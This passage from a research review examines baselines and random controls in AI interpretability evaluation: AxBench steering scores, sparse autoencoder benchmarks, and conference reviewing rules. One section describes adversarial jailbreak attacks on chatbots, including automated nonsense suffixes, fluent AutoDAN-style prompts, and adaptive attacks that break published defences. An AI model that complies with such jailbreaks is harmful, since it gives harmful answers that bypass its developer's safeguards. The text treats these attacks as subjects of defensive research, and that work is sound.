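The table gives averages over the four layers, along with steering scores for one layer of the larger model. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. LoReFT trains small edits to the activations. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

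| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) | Steering, Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.191 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.186 |
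| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.108 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

In detection, the difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically indistinguishable, and a classifier that only counts words came close to all three. Its AUROC exceeded chance by 0.414, which is 94% of the 0.442 margin for the difference in means. Part of its success may come from the data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a detector can raise its score by recognising which model wrote a passage. The hard negatives limit this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that word counts exploit statistical biases in generated text. Without the word-count baseline, though, a reader might take an AUROC of 0.94 as proof of a sophisticated detector.

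Prompting was clearly the best way to steer the larger model, while LoReFT roughly matched it on the smaller one. The paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is true of prompting and the difference in means but not of every simple method. Linear probes were excellent detectors but steered worse than the autoencoders. The difference in means only narrowly beat the autoencoders at layer 31 of the larger model, scoring 0.158 against 0.140 and winning 52.2% of the comparisons.

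Some of the design favoured the autoencoders, since every concept on the list was the description of one of their latents. But the descriptions were often poor. Wu and colleagues say the descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss higher-level ideas, which they think partly explains the autoencoders' low scores. For the smaller model, the researchers also had to use autoencoders trained on its version without chat training.

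Wu and colleagues checked whether bad descriptions explained the result by using the labelled examples to pick, for each concept, the latent that best detected it. This raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. The latent that best detects a concept may therefore not be one that makes the model talk about it, and several replies to AxBench start from this point.

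### Choosing latents by their effect

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to certain input from latents that influence the output. In one example, a latent is active on the word "primary", and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". Another latent promotes the word "hair", and amplifying it by the right amount makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

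They find the second kind with an output score. First, they multiply a latent's direction by the matrix that turns a model's final activations into word predictions, and list the 20 tokens the latent promotes most. They then run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the latent turned up strongly. For the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, they compute

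P = (1 − r / V) × p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P caused by turning the latent up. This takes very little compute and no labelled data.

Arad and colleagues applied the score to AxBench's concepts for the larger model and dropped every latent below a threshold.

| Sparse autoencoder steering on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
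|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun by Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but a large part of it appears before any selection. The filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, relative to their own rerun. At layer 31, repeating the experiment without the filter had already nearly tripled the score.

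Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun may differ because AxBench hadn't released the instructions it sampled, or because the external judge is unstable. Luck in sampling the instructions is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.247 at layer 31. Each answer scores at most 2 and each average covers 500 concepts, so even if all of a concept's answers were equally good or bad, the standard error of the difference between the two runs would be at most about 0.05. A systematic difference seems more likely. For example, the general recipe in Arad and colleagues' paper passes the activations through the autoencoder and back, while AxBench adds the latent's direction to the original activations.

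Whatever the cause, it complicates the comparison with other methods, because Arad and colleagues reran only the autoencoders. Their filtered autoencoders beat ReFT-r1's published score of 0.401 at layer 31 and reached 87% of its published 0.630 at layer 20. If the rerun conditions were easier for every method, rerunning ReFT-r1 would have raised its score too.

Filtering also removes a concept from the autoencoders' average when its latent falls below the threshold, but the published scores of the other methods still cover all 500 concepts. In a separate experiment, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents. The remaining latents would suit a team willing to have a model talk about any concept that can be steered. If a team needs a particular concept, though, filtering might provide only a useful warning that the latent for that concept won't work.

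Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose which latents to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy, and that similar latents can help. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tests whether geometry can predict which latents will steer. The share of latents that didn't respond even at the greatest steering strength tried ranged from 2.7% at one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at another, so the choice of layer alone could change a method's rank.

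Other researchers improved the trained methods instead. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a follow-up that shares several authors with AxBench, trains a direction on preferred and dispreferred answers. It reports that this method trails prompting on AxBench by much less than earlier trained methods did.

### When the concepts fit the latents

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in May 2026 that the autoencoders' low scores were largely due to Neuronpedia's descriptions. They replaced the descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. Their pipeline treats each latent as a classifier that predicts a given tag when the latent is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored these predictions with F1, adjusted for how common the tag is. They discarded rare tags and latents with a low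 output score, then kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag. They evaluated the method on 11 forums and two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, although prompting remained better. Two controls make the result more convincing. Jørgensen and Hansen ran 100 random latents with their old Neuronpedia descriptions through the same evaluation, and the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so the new procedure didn't raise scores by itself, unlike in Arad and colleagues' rerun. They also tuned the pipeline on only one layer and seven of the forums, leaving the other layer and four forums for testing.

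Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using the same steering strength for every latent, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose it separately for every concept, so this supposed improvement over AxBench is not a difference. Removing the output score from the pipeline also made only a modest difference, so most of the gain seems to come from matching latents to labels better.

This is arguably still the method that AxBench tested, since the latents come from the same family of autoencoders and nobody retrained them for the task. If the claim is that these latents contain directions that can steer a model, the new result supports it, and AxBench's low scores were due more to the descriptions than to the directions.

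However, the procedure for steering a model toward a chosen concept has changed considerably. AxBench fixes the concept first and tests whether each method can produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen search many tags and latents for the pairs that fit best, and test those. The autoencoder also now needs labelled text, so it loses its main advantage over supervised methods. Their comparison doesn't include the natural baseline with equal supervision, which is a difference in means computed from the same tagged posts.

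The comparison with LoRA is also a problem because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts too, possibly because a short tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand than many Neuronpedia descriptions, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. "On par with LoRA" therefore compares two methods on different concepts. Showing whether they are on par would require a new LoRA run on the Stack Exchange tags.

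Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with latents in products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label describes its causal effect.

### SAEBench and its audit

AxBench compares different kinds of method, while SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) mainly compares sparse autoencoders with one another. Developers use it to decide whether a new design or training setting is an improvement. According to Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), SAEBench was still the standard suite in May 2026, and its maintainers had added a test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 probing datasets. Chanin helped write SAEBench, so he is partly criticizing his own work.

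Chanin examined six of its measures. Two test how well a few latents can classify text, one scores written descriptions of latents, and one, RAVEL, checks whether latents can change one fact about an entity without disturbing others. The remaining two work by deleting latents:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a biased classifier, for instance on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after the deletion.
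- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether deleting the latents for one class damages the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes.

He first scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of those five scores, the scores of two autoencoders, each scored once, must differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

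| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Original probing test, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last measure, an autoencoder would need to score nearly twice the average for a single run to distinguish it from an average one.

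SCR and TPP have a more serious problem than noise. When Chanin trained autoencoders and scored them at intervals, both scores fell during training when computed by deleting 500 latents. A developer who trusted them would conclude that training made the autoencoder worse. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder for artificial data in which the true features are known. At its usual setting, SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. He recommends that researchers stop using either measure.

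The probing tests tracked the true quality of the artificial autoencoders reasonably well, and the version with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure overall. But most measures couldn't separate similar designs. Chanin trained four close variants of one design with three seeds each. He could confidently distinguish differences between the variants from chance on only seven of 34 measures, and four of those seven were simple reconstruction scores. On many of the others, each seed produced a different winner, so a developer who ran the suite once would probably pick whichever variant had a lucky seed.

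The audit's strongest evidence comes from artificial data, and Chanin accepts that a measure that passes may still be wrong for real language models. The failures are harder to dismiss, particularly the falling scores, which appeared on Gemma-2-2B, a real language model. They also suggest an easy safeguard. If every benchmark table included an untrained autoencoder as a random control and, where possible, a perfect one as a ceiling, readers could see at once when a score measures the wrong thing.

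### Circuits, attacks and defences

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues (2025), has two tracks. The first scores methods that find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. The second scores methods that find where a network represents an intermediate quantity, such as the carried digit in a sum. Supervised methods did best on the second track, and sparse autoencoder latents were no better than ordinary neurons. This result is similar to AxBench's, but on a task where prompting can't serve as a baseline.

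Research on attacks and defences often neglects the strength of the opponent used in testing. An author can make a defence look strong by attacking it weakly, just as an author can make a new detector look good by leaving the baseline untuned. RobustBench, a leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, runs the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every image classifier, so authors don't choose how hard their own defence is attacked. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues (2024), similarly tests 33 language models and defences against 18 ways of eliciting harmful answers. One of these is to make the harmful request directly, which shows how much a more elaborate attack adds.

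| Benchmark | What it scores | Comparisons that come with it | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Detecting concepts and steering toward them | Prompting, fine-tuning, difference in means, probes, word counts | Prompting steers best on average |
| SAEBench | Quality of sparse autoencoders | Other autoencoder designs | Two of six audited measures are unreliable |
| MIB | Locating mechanisms and intermediate quantities | Supervised and unsupervised methods, ordinary neurons | Autoencoder latents do no better than neurons |
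| RobustBench | Image classifiers under attack | Earlier defences, all facing the same attacks | Many defences are weaker than first reported |
| HarmBench | Attacks on language models and defences against them | Direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, automated attacks | No attack or defence works everywhere |

### How baseline suites fail

Baselines go out of date, which is easy to miss when papers copy published scores. On AxBench, prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while sparse autoencoders scored about 0.165 on both. Prompting probably works better still on newer models, so a paper that steers a 2026 model and compares the result with AxBench's published prompting score would be using a much weaker baseline than prompting the 2026 model itself. Benchmarks of defences have a similar problem, because a defence that survives a fixed set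 of attacks may fail against a newer one.

A ready-made baseline can also be badly tuned. To save compute, Wu and colleagues chose training settings for most of the activation-based methods by their detection scores and reused those settings for steering. One of these methods, the supervised steering vector, trains a direction to make the model produce the desired text. It had an AUROC of 0.912 in detection, but its steering score of 0.026 was the lowest in the ranking, and one of its sample answers is gibberish. Better settings might have improved its steering. Anyone who copies the 0.026 into a new paper will easily beat a method that sounds like a serious competitor.

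People who build a benchmark often include a method of their own in the ranking. AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, which is the best of its single-direction steering methods. The search ranges listed for ReFT-r1 on the smaller model allow 192 combinations of settings, while the autoencoders were used off the shelf. HarmBench also introduced a new defence. AxBench's ranking is more credible because ReFT-r1 loses to prompting and, on average, to every form of fine-tuning, but its large lead over the other steering methods deserves an independent check.

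AxBench uses GPT-4o-mini to write the positive examples, write the steering prompts and grade the answers. If the model gives higher grades to text in its own style, methods that learn from its text gain an advantage over autoencoders, which learned from other data. The grading prompt also bases the score for following instructions only on whether the answer is on topic, so a false or useless answer can get full marks.

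Some grades also appear to be wrong. The paper's appendix includes a steered answer about sunshine, picnics and laughter that never mentions natural selection. The appendix lists its grades as 0 for containing enjoyable experiences and 2 for relating to the question about natural selection. The preceding example has identical grades, so this may be a copying mistake. But Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that clearly matched the concept and still received a 0. In a small trial with Danish students, they found that people tended to be more generous than the model on some grades, but they found no clear evidence that the model favours particular methods.

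Once a test is public, authors can fit their methods to it, often without meaning to. Wu and colleagues also tested on the ten concepts they used for tuning, though this affects only a small part of the total. Arad and colleagues report four thresholds for the output score. At layer 20, the average was 0.373 with a threshold of 0.001, 0.338 with 0.01, and 0.546 with 0.1. A reader who adopts the best threshold is choosing by test score, which is how Kantamneni and Engels got their early false wins. Jørgensen and Hansen reserved forums and a layer, which is a better model for later entries.

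The choice of task may matter most. AxBench's steering task rewards following instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. Safety researchers also care about cases where instructions fail, such as when a user writes a jailbreak to override the developer's prompt. Wu and colleagues mention this weakness as a reason to study steering, but their tests don't include attempts to undo the steering. A method that resisted such attempts better than a prompt would not rank higher for it.

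## Papers that show a simple method is enough

Some papers mainly show that a simple method, or even a partly random one, does about as well as the published methods in a field, without proposing a new method themselves. Examples include Melis and colleagues' paper on a re-tuned LSTM and Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study.

Researchers writing these papers usually choose a group of published methods, recreate the tests on which those methods did well, and carefully tune a simple method. They then give every method the same data, network and tuning budget, and report which of the published advantages remain.

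### Earlier cases in machine learning

In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues compared neural recommendation systems, which suggest things like films or products, with simpler heuristics. According to Ellington and colleagues, six of the seven neural methods that could be reproduced often lost to heuristics such as recommending whatever similar users liked.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim re-examined metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Recent papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Under equal conditions, Musgrave and colleagues found that the real improvement was marginal at best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), compared ways of training a classifier to cope with a new kind of image, such as sketches instead of photographs.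 Across seven datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than about one percentage point on average. Zeng and colleagues (2022) turned to long-term forecasting, where one-layer linear models outperformed the Transformers they tested on nine datasets. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.)

These well-known cases probably exaggerate how often a simple method is enough, because researchers write such papers about the fields where simple methods work. Ellington and colleagues chose their 36 tasks without seeing any baseline results. Their automatic baselines recovered a median of 95.5% of the deep learning method's gain over a trivial predictor, but less than half on six tasks. In all six, the input was raw sequences, structures or atomic coordinates instead of a table of features. The baselines did well on several other tasks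 with such inputs, so the type of input doesn't fully explain the failures.

### Saliency maps on random networks

In interpretability, critics often compare a tool against a random control instead of a simple method. If the tool gives the same result on a network that has learned nothing, that result can't be evidence of what a trained network learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter for a classifier's prediction. Researchers had often chosen between mapping methods by how convincing the maps looked. Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests, comparing a trained network's maps first with those of a network of the same design with random weights, and then with those of one trained on the same data with shuffled labels. A network can memorise shuffled labels but can't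 learn from them which features distinguish a bird, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

For some methods, the maps hardly changed. One was Guided Backprop, which traces a prediction back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way, producing sharp, attractive pictures. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, also names Guided Grad-CAM and lists the three similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used so they didn't have to judge the maps by eye.

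"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines without using a model or training data. The methods least sensitive to randomisation produced the maps most like the edge detector's. An edge detector would outline a bird in an image whatever the network predicted, so a map that shows the same outline doesn't necessarily explain why the network predicted "bird".

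A method that fails these tests is unsuitable for debugging a model or explaining what it learned, but passing them proves much less. A method that turned a network's weights into meaningless noise would pass, because the noise would change whenever the weights did. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2023) showed that uninformative maps can score well. It also pointed out that when researchers randomise only the layers nearest the output, strong signals from the earlier layers still tend to affect the prediction. Even a perfectly accurate map should then stay partly the same, so some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation doesn't prove that a method has failed.

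Some papers now routinely include this check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomises the layers of its image classifier and reports how much the maps change. The maps were more similar by one correlation measure than by another, so authors should choose the measure before seeing the results.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

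| Version of the model | What Heap and colleagues changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | They used the model's weights from before training |
| Re-randomised | They replaced all weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | They did the same but kept the learned vectors that represent tokens |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared |

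A large language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marks in a passage showed where the latent was active. Latents from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models, and much better than those from the noise control. Reconstruction scores followed a broadly similar pattern.

A random network can score well because text already has structure. If an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most entries of z at zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. For example, a latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and the network needs no training to produce it. Heap and colleagues' toy experiments suggest that random networks may also make their inputs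 sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

The control therefore rules out using a high average interpretability score as proof that the latents reveal learned computation. Trained models could still have better latents that the score doesn't distinguish, and Heap and colleagues found signs of this. For each latent they took the share pₜ of its activation that falls on each token t in its strongest examples, and computed the entropy

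H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there stood for more abstract ideas, while in random models it tended to stay low. But the noise control had high entropy everywhere, so high entropy is a good sign only when the latent is also easy to describe. Heap and colleagues call their entropy analysis preliminary and say they aren't claiming that autoencoders learn nothing extra from a trained model.

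### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which latents are active, and a decoder, which holds their directions. One control fixes the decoder at random directions, and another fixes the encoder so that each latent's activation pattern is random. A third, called "soft-frozen", keeps each decoder direction close to its random starting value.

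Their abstract reports that these controls match fully trained autoencoders, but the full results for one autoencoder design on Gemma-2-2B are less even.

| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Concept matching | Targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

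The abstract reports the frozen decoder's score for concept matching and the soft-frozen decoder's score for targeted edits, but no single control matched the trained autoencoder on both tests. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, with three seeds per autoencoder. The trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variation explained, 21 for concept matching and 20 for targeted edits.

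Raw scores also make the controls look stronger than they are, because even a useless autoencoder can score well above zero. On Llama, one autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained none of the variation and scored 0.500 on concept matching, which is chance, yet it scored 0.485 on targeted edits. On the same edits, the trained autoencoder of that design scored 0.527 and the frozen-encoder version scored 0.498. The frozen encoder's score is 94% of the trained one's, but if 0.485 is the floor, it recovers only 0.013 / 0.042, or 31%, of the gain from training. The 0.042 gap also means that this editing test barely distinguishes a trained autoencoder from a useless one on that layer.

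Whether the soft-frozen version counts as random depends on how much it can learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability of about 10⁻³¹⁶ that a given feature lies within the range of any of its 73,728 directions. A latent therefore has practically no chance of lining up with a feature exactly, but it can still move a long way towards one. If it starts at right angles to a feature and keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, it can reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to the feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

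A stricter version partly answers this objection. Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which cuts the possible similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, and the concept score from 0.659 to 0.637. Much of the score on these tests therefore seems achievable with little learning.

The TopK design, which recovered true features best in the artificial test, also did best on a second artificial dataset with correlated features. This success didn't carry over to real activations, where its partly random versions remained competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how the field evaluates autoencoders, but they don't conclude that the technique is hopeless. They ask anyone who introduces a new design to train the three controls beside it, use several seeds where possible, and interpret the gap on each measure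 separately.

### When the control fails, as it should

A random control is only useful if a good method can beat it clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives an example, with a method that looks for readable features in single dimensions of a language model's activations without training an autoencoder. The average score was 0.801 on the trained Qwen model and 0.608 on a random copy. None of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75 in random copies of Qwen and Gemma, although 11 did in a random Mistral. The random scores stayed above 0.5 because similarities between input tokens survive random layers, which is close to Heap and colleagues' explanation.

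*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making the comparison a formal hypothesis test. Its title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. A simple version of such a test runs the same method on B random networks and counts how many, k, score at least as high as the trained one:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With three random networks, the p-value can't fall below 0.25, however large the gap, but nineteen are enough to reach 0.05. For probes, the paper's test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects considerably smaller. Researchers can also re-randomise only some blocks of a network. This is a stricter control than randomising everything because the rest of the network keeps what it learned.

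Some authors now plan these controls in advance. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) studies how language models choose rhymes, and registers its predictions for two controls, random features and a random-weight model, before running them. Three models with fresh random weights and three with shuffled weights behaved as predicted. One registered threshold made no sense for common words, and the paper discloses the replacement. Without registration, nobody outside the project would have known about the change. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares five trained autoencoders with five random-decoder ones, so running several seeds is also spreading.

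### Simple defences against adversarial prompts

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published an automatic attack on chatbots. It searches for apparently meaningless text that makes the model comply when a user adds it to a harmful request. Jain and colleagues responded the same year with *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, which tried standard ideas from computer security and image recognition before anyone built more elaborate defenses.

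One defence rejects any prompt with high perplexity. This worked well against the attack, since ordinary users seldom type long strings of nonsense, but it also rejects some innocent requests. Another has a second language model paraphrase the prompt first, which tends to break up the string but can make the answer worse. A third is adversarial training.

Jain and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the defence. In image recognition, such attackers had defeated many simple filters. With text, they had difficulty finding strings that both looked natural and worked, and each attempt took a lot of compute. Jain and colleagues left open whether defenders had a lasting advantage or the search algorithms available in 2023 were just weak.

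Later attacks made the perplexity filter less useful. Automated methods such as AutoDAN write fluent jailbreaks, which a filter for nonsense is not designed to catch. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of them. The filter is still a fair minimum baseline for a new defence against nonsense strings, but beating it is little evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who writes in plain English.

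### A bigger model as the baseline

A model's score on a safety benchmark may rise simply because the model became more capable. To examine this problem, Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, using the weighted sum of results on general tests that captures the most variation between models. They then measured how closely scores on each safety benchmark tracked the capability score.

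"Safetywashing" found that many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Others didn't, and on tests of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. If a benchmark tracks capability, a developer can present an ordinary improvement as progress in safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

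The natural baseline is therefore a model of equal capability without the new safety method. Researchers can estimate its score by fitting a line to existing models:

gain beyond capability = safety score − (a + b × capability score)

If a = 20 and b = 0.8 (invented numbers), the line predicts a safety score of 60 for a model with a capability of 50. After training with a new method, the model's safety score rises to 66, but its capability also rises, to 56, for which the line predicts 64.8. Only 1.2 of the 6 points are evidence that the method improved safety by more than the capability gain predicts.

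Some of the correlation may be due to safety training rather than capability, since newer models tend to have more of both. Gains from capability can also be real gains in safety. A person who asks about a medicine benefits from a true answer whether or not a safety team was responsible for it. Ren and colleagues' result matters mainly for deciding where the field should spend its effort, since improvements that come with scale will probably arrive without specialised research.

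### How critics get it wrong

Critics have an incentive to neglect the complicated method, just as authors have an incentive to neglect baselines. A critic's paper is interesting only if the simple method ties or wins, so extra work on the complicated method can only weaken the result. Critics can reassure readers by reproducing the published score before changing anything. If the rebuilt method scores lower, nobody can tell whether the original claim was wrong or the rebuild was flawed. Critics can also give more resources to the complicated method than to the simple one, much as Smith and colleagues did when they retrained their losing autoencoders on chat data.

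Critics can also choose tasks that suit the simple method. When a linear probe already scores 0.999, no competitor can beat it by much. A critic who claims that a whole technique is unnecessary should also test it on the tasks its supporters consider most favourable.

The most common statistical mistake is to treat a difference that isn't significant as evidence of equality. In Korznikov and colleagues' concept test, the trained autoencoder scored 0.029 higher than the frozen decoder, which wasn't a significant difference. With three seeds for each, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. That is compatible with a tie, but also with the frozen decoder losing over a third of the trained autoencoder's 0.22 advantage over guessing. A critic who wants to show equality should state in advance how small a difference would be negligible, then run enough seeds for the whole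 interval to fall within that range.

Two methods can also tie because the test doesn't detect the difference between them, as can happen on SAEBench. Chanin compared how different SAEBench measures rank the same autoencoders. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders and 0.08 for four similar ones, so the measures hardly agreed on how to rank the similar ones.

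### Reception and rewards

Leading conferences have accepted several of these papers. NeurIPS made Adebayo and colleagues' paper a spotlight in 2018, and ICML accepted Kantamneni and colleagues' study in 2025 and Korznikov and colleagues' in 2026. This fits Karl and colleagues' point that it is easier to publish the failure of somebody else's established method than the failure of one's own. These examples don't show how often such papers are accepted, because rejected ones are harder to find.

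A refutation attracts more attention when its target is popular, which gives critics a reason to wait. Researchers had been claiming large advances in metric learning for about four years by the time Musgrave and colleagues published their check of those claims. Ellington and colleagues' automatic baselines could shorten such delays.

Broad claims also attract more attention. In their online abstract, Korznikov and colleagues write that autoencoders recover only 9% of true features and "fail at their core task". In their abstract in the ICML programme, they limit the finding to three of four designs and conclude that current measures can't certify meaningful features. One version of Heap and colleagues' paper similarly suggests that autoencoders give limited insight into what a model computes, while a later version restricts the criticism to average scores. The experiments support only the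 narrower claims, but someone who read only the first announcement would have seen only the broader ones. Such corrections are easy to miss, which is one argument for a separate conference track for refutations and replies to them.

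## What reviewers and conferences ask for

Reviewers can ask for a missing baseline before they accept a paper, whereas a refutation corrects the paper after publication. Conferences use written rules to try to influence what reviewers ask for. A conference can require authors to run a comparison, to disclose how they ran it, or to provide evidence that matches their claims. The invented team with the false-answer detector would have to do something different in each case.

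| Kind of rule | What the team has to do | How a weak comparison can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory comparison | Run the text classifier | The team runs it with poor settings |
| Disclosure | Report the settings, trials and compute behind each result | The team openly reports that it tried no classifier |
| Evidence matched to the claim | Run the classifier, or claim only that false answers are detectable | Reviewers don't notice that the claim is too broad |

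### Mandatory comparisons

Conferences seldom require a particular comparison. NeurIPS (2026) comes closest in its guidelines for "Use-Inspired" papers, which address a specific real-world need. These papers should compare a new method with "any commonly used non-ML approaches as well as baseline ML methods". This would cover many of the fluid solvers that McGreivy and Hakim examined, where the non-ML approach is a standard numerical method. But authors choose their paper's type, NeurIPS expects most to choose "General", and the general criteria don't require such a comparison.

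NeurIPS asks reviewers of competition proposals, "Are baselines available and credible?" This is sensible for competitions because many teams will later compare their entries with the organisers' baselines.

A conference would struggle to write a baseline requirement that fits every paper. A proof or a dataset may involve no method to compare, and any baseline the conference named would soon be out of date. But benchmark builders can require specific baselines in a results table, because everyone who uses the benchmark works on the same task.

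### Disclosure of tuning and compute

NeurIPS requires authors to answer a checklist of questions with yes, no or not applicable, and rejects papers without review if they omit it. One question is whether the paper comes with the code and data to reproduce its main results, including those for "your new method and baselines". NeurIPS (2022) used the same wording four years earlier. Authors also state whether they report their hyperparameters, how they chose them, and the compute for each experiment. They should disclose if the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, for instance because some runs failed. Answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

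An author can complete this checklist honestly without revealing unequal tuning. The compute total covers the whole project, so it doesn't show whether the new method had 50 trials and the baseline only one. The *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) from NAACL, a language processing conference, was more specific. For results that involved a hyperparameter search, it covered the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the bounds for each hyperparameter and the method of choosing values. Dodge and colleagues had found that few papers reported the number of trials or the bounds.

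Such checklists would be more useful for judging baselines if authors gave the number of trials, the search ranges and the compute in two columns, one for the new method and one for its strongest competitor. A reviewer could then see a 50-to-1 difference in trials or compute without rerunning anything, although hand tuning and the choice of search ranges would still be hard to measure.

### Evidence matched to the claim

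Most conferences rely on a general standard of evidence. ICML (2026) asks reviewers whether a paper's claims are well supported and suggests "checking whether hypotheses are actually tested by the experiments". Its instructions for the main-track review form don't mention baselines, so reviewers have to infer that a claim of improvement needs a baseline, though they can cite "weak evaluation" as a reason to reject.

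Organisers of language-processing conferences have been more direct. In *ACL’23 Peer Review Policies*, Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki (2023) told reviewers who count a system's performance as a strength to "check that the baseline is sufficiently strong and well-tuned". ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by the field's main conferences, now lists poorly tuned baselines among common problems with papers. The entry covers prompts, so it would apply to an author who works for a week on a new steering method and writes one quick prompt as the baseline.

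*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepts papers based on whether convincing evidence supports their claims and whether some of its readers would be interested. It doesn't require novelty or a top score. The detector team could therefore report its 0.90 beside the classifier's 0.86 and still have a publishable paper, as long as it described the advantage accurately. In the invented model of peer review, these criteria narrow the gap in acceptance rates that rewards neglecting strong baselines. The team could also avoid the comparison by claiming less, but readers would then at least know that it hadn't shown its design to be better.

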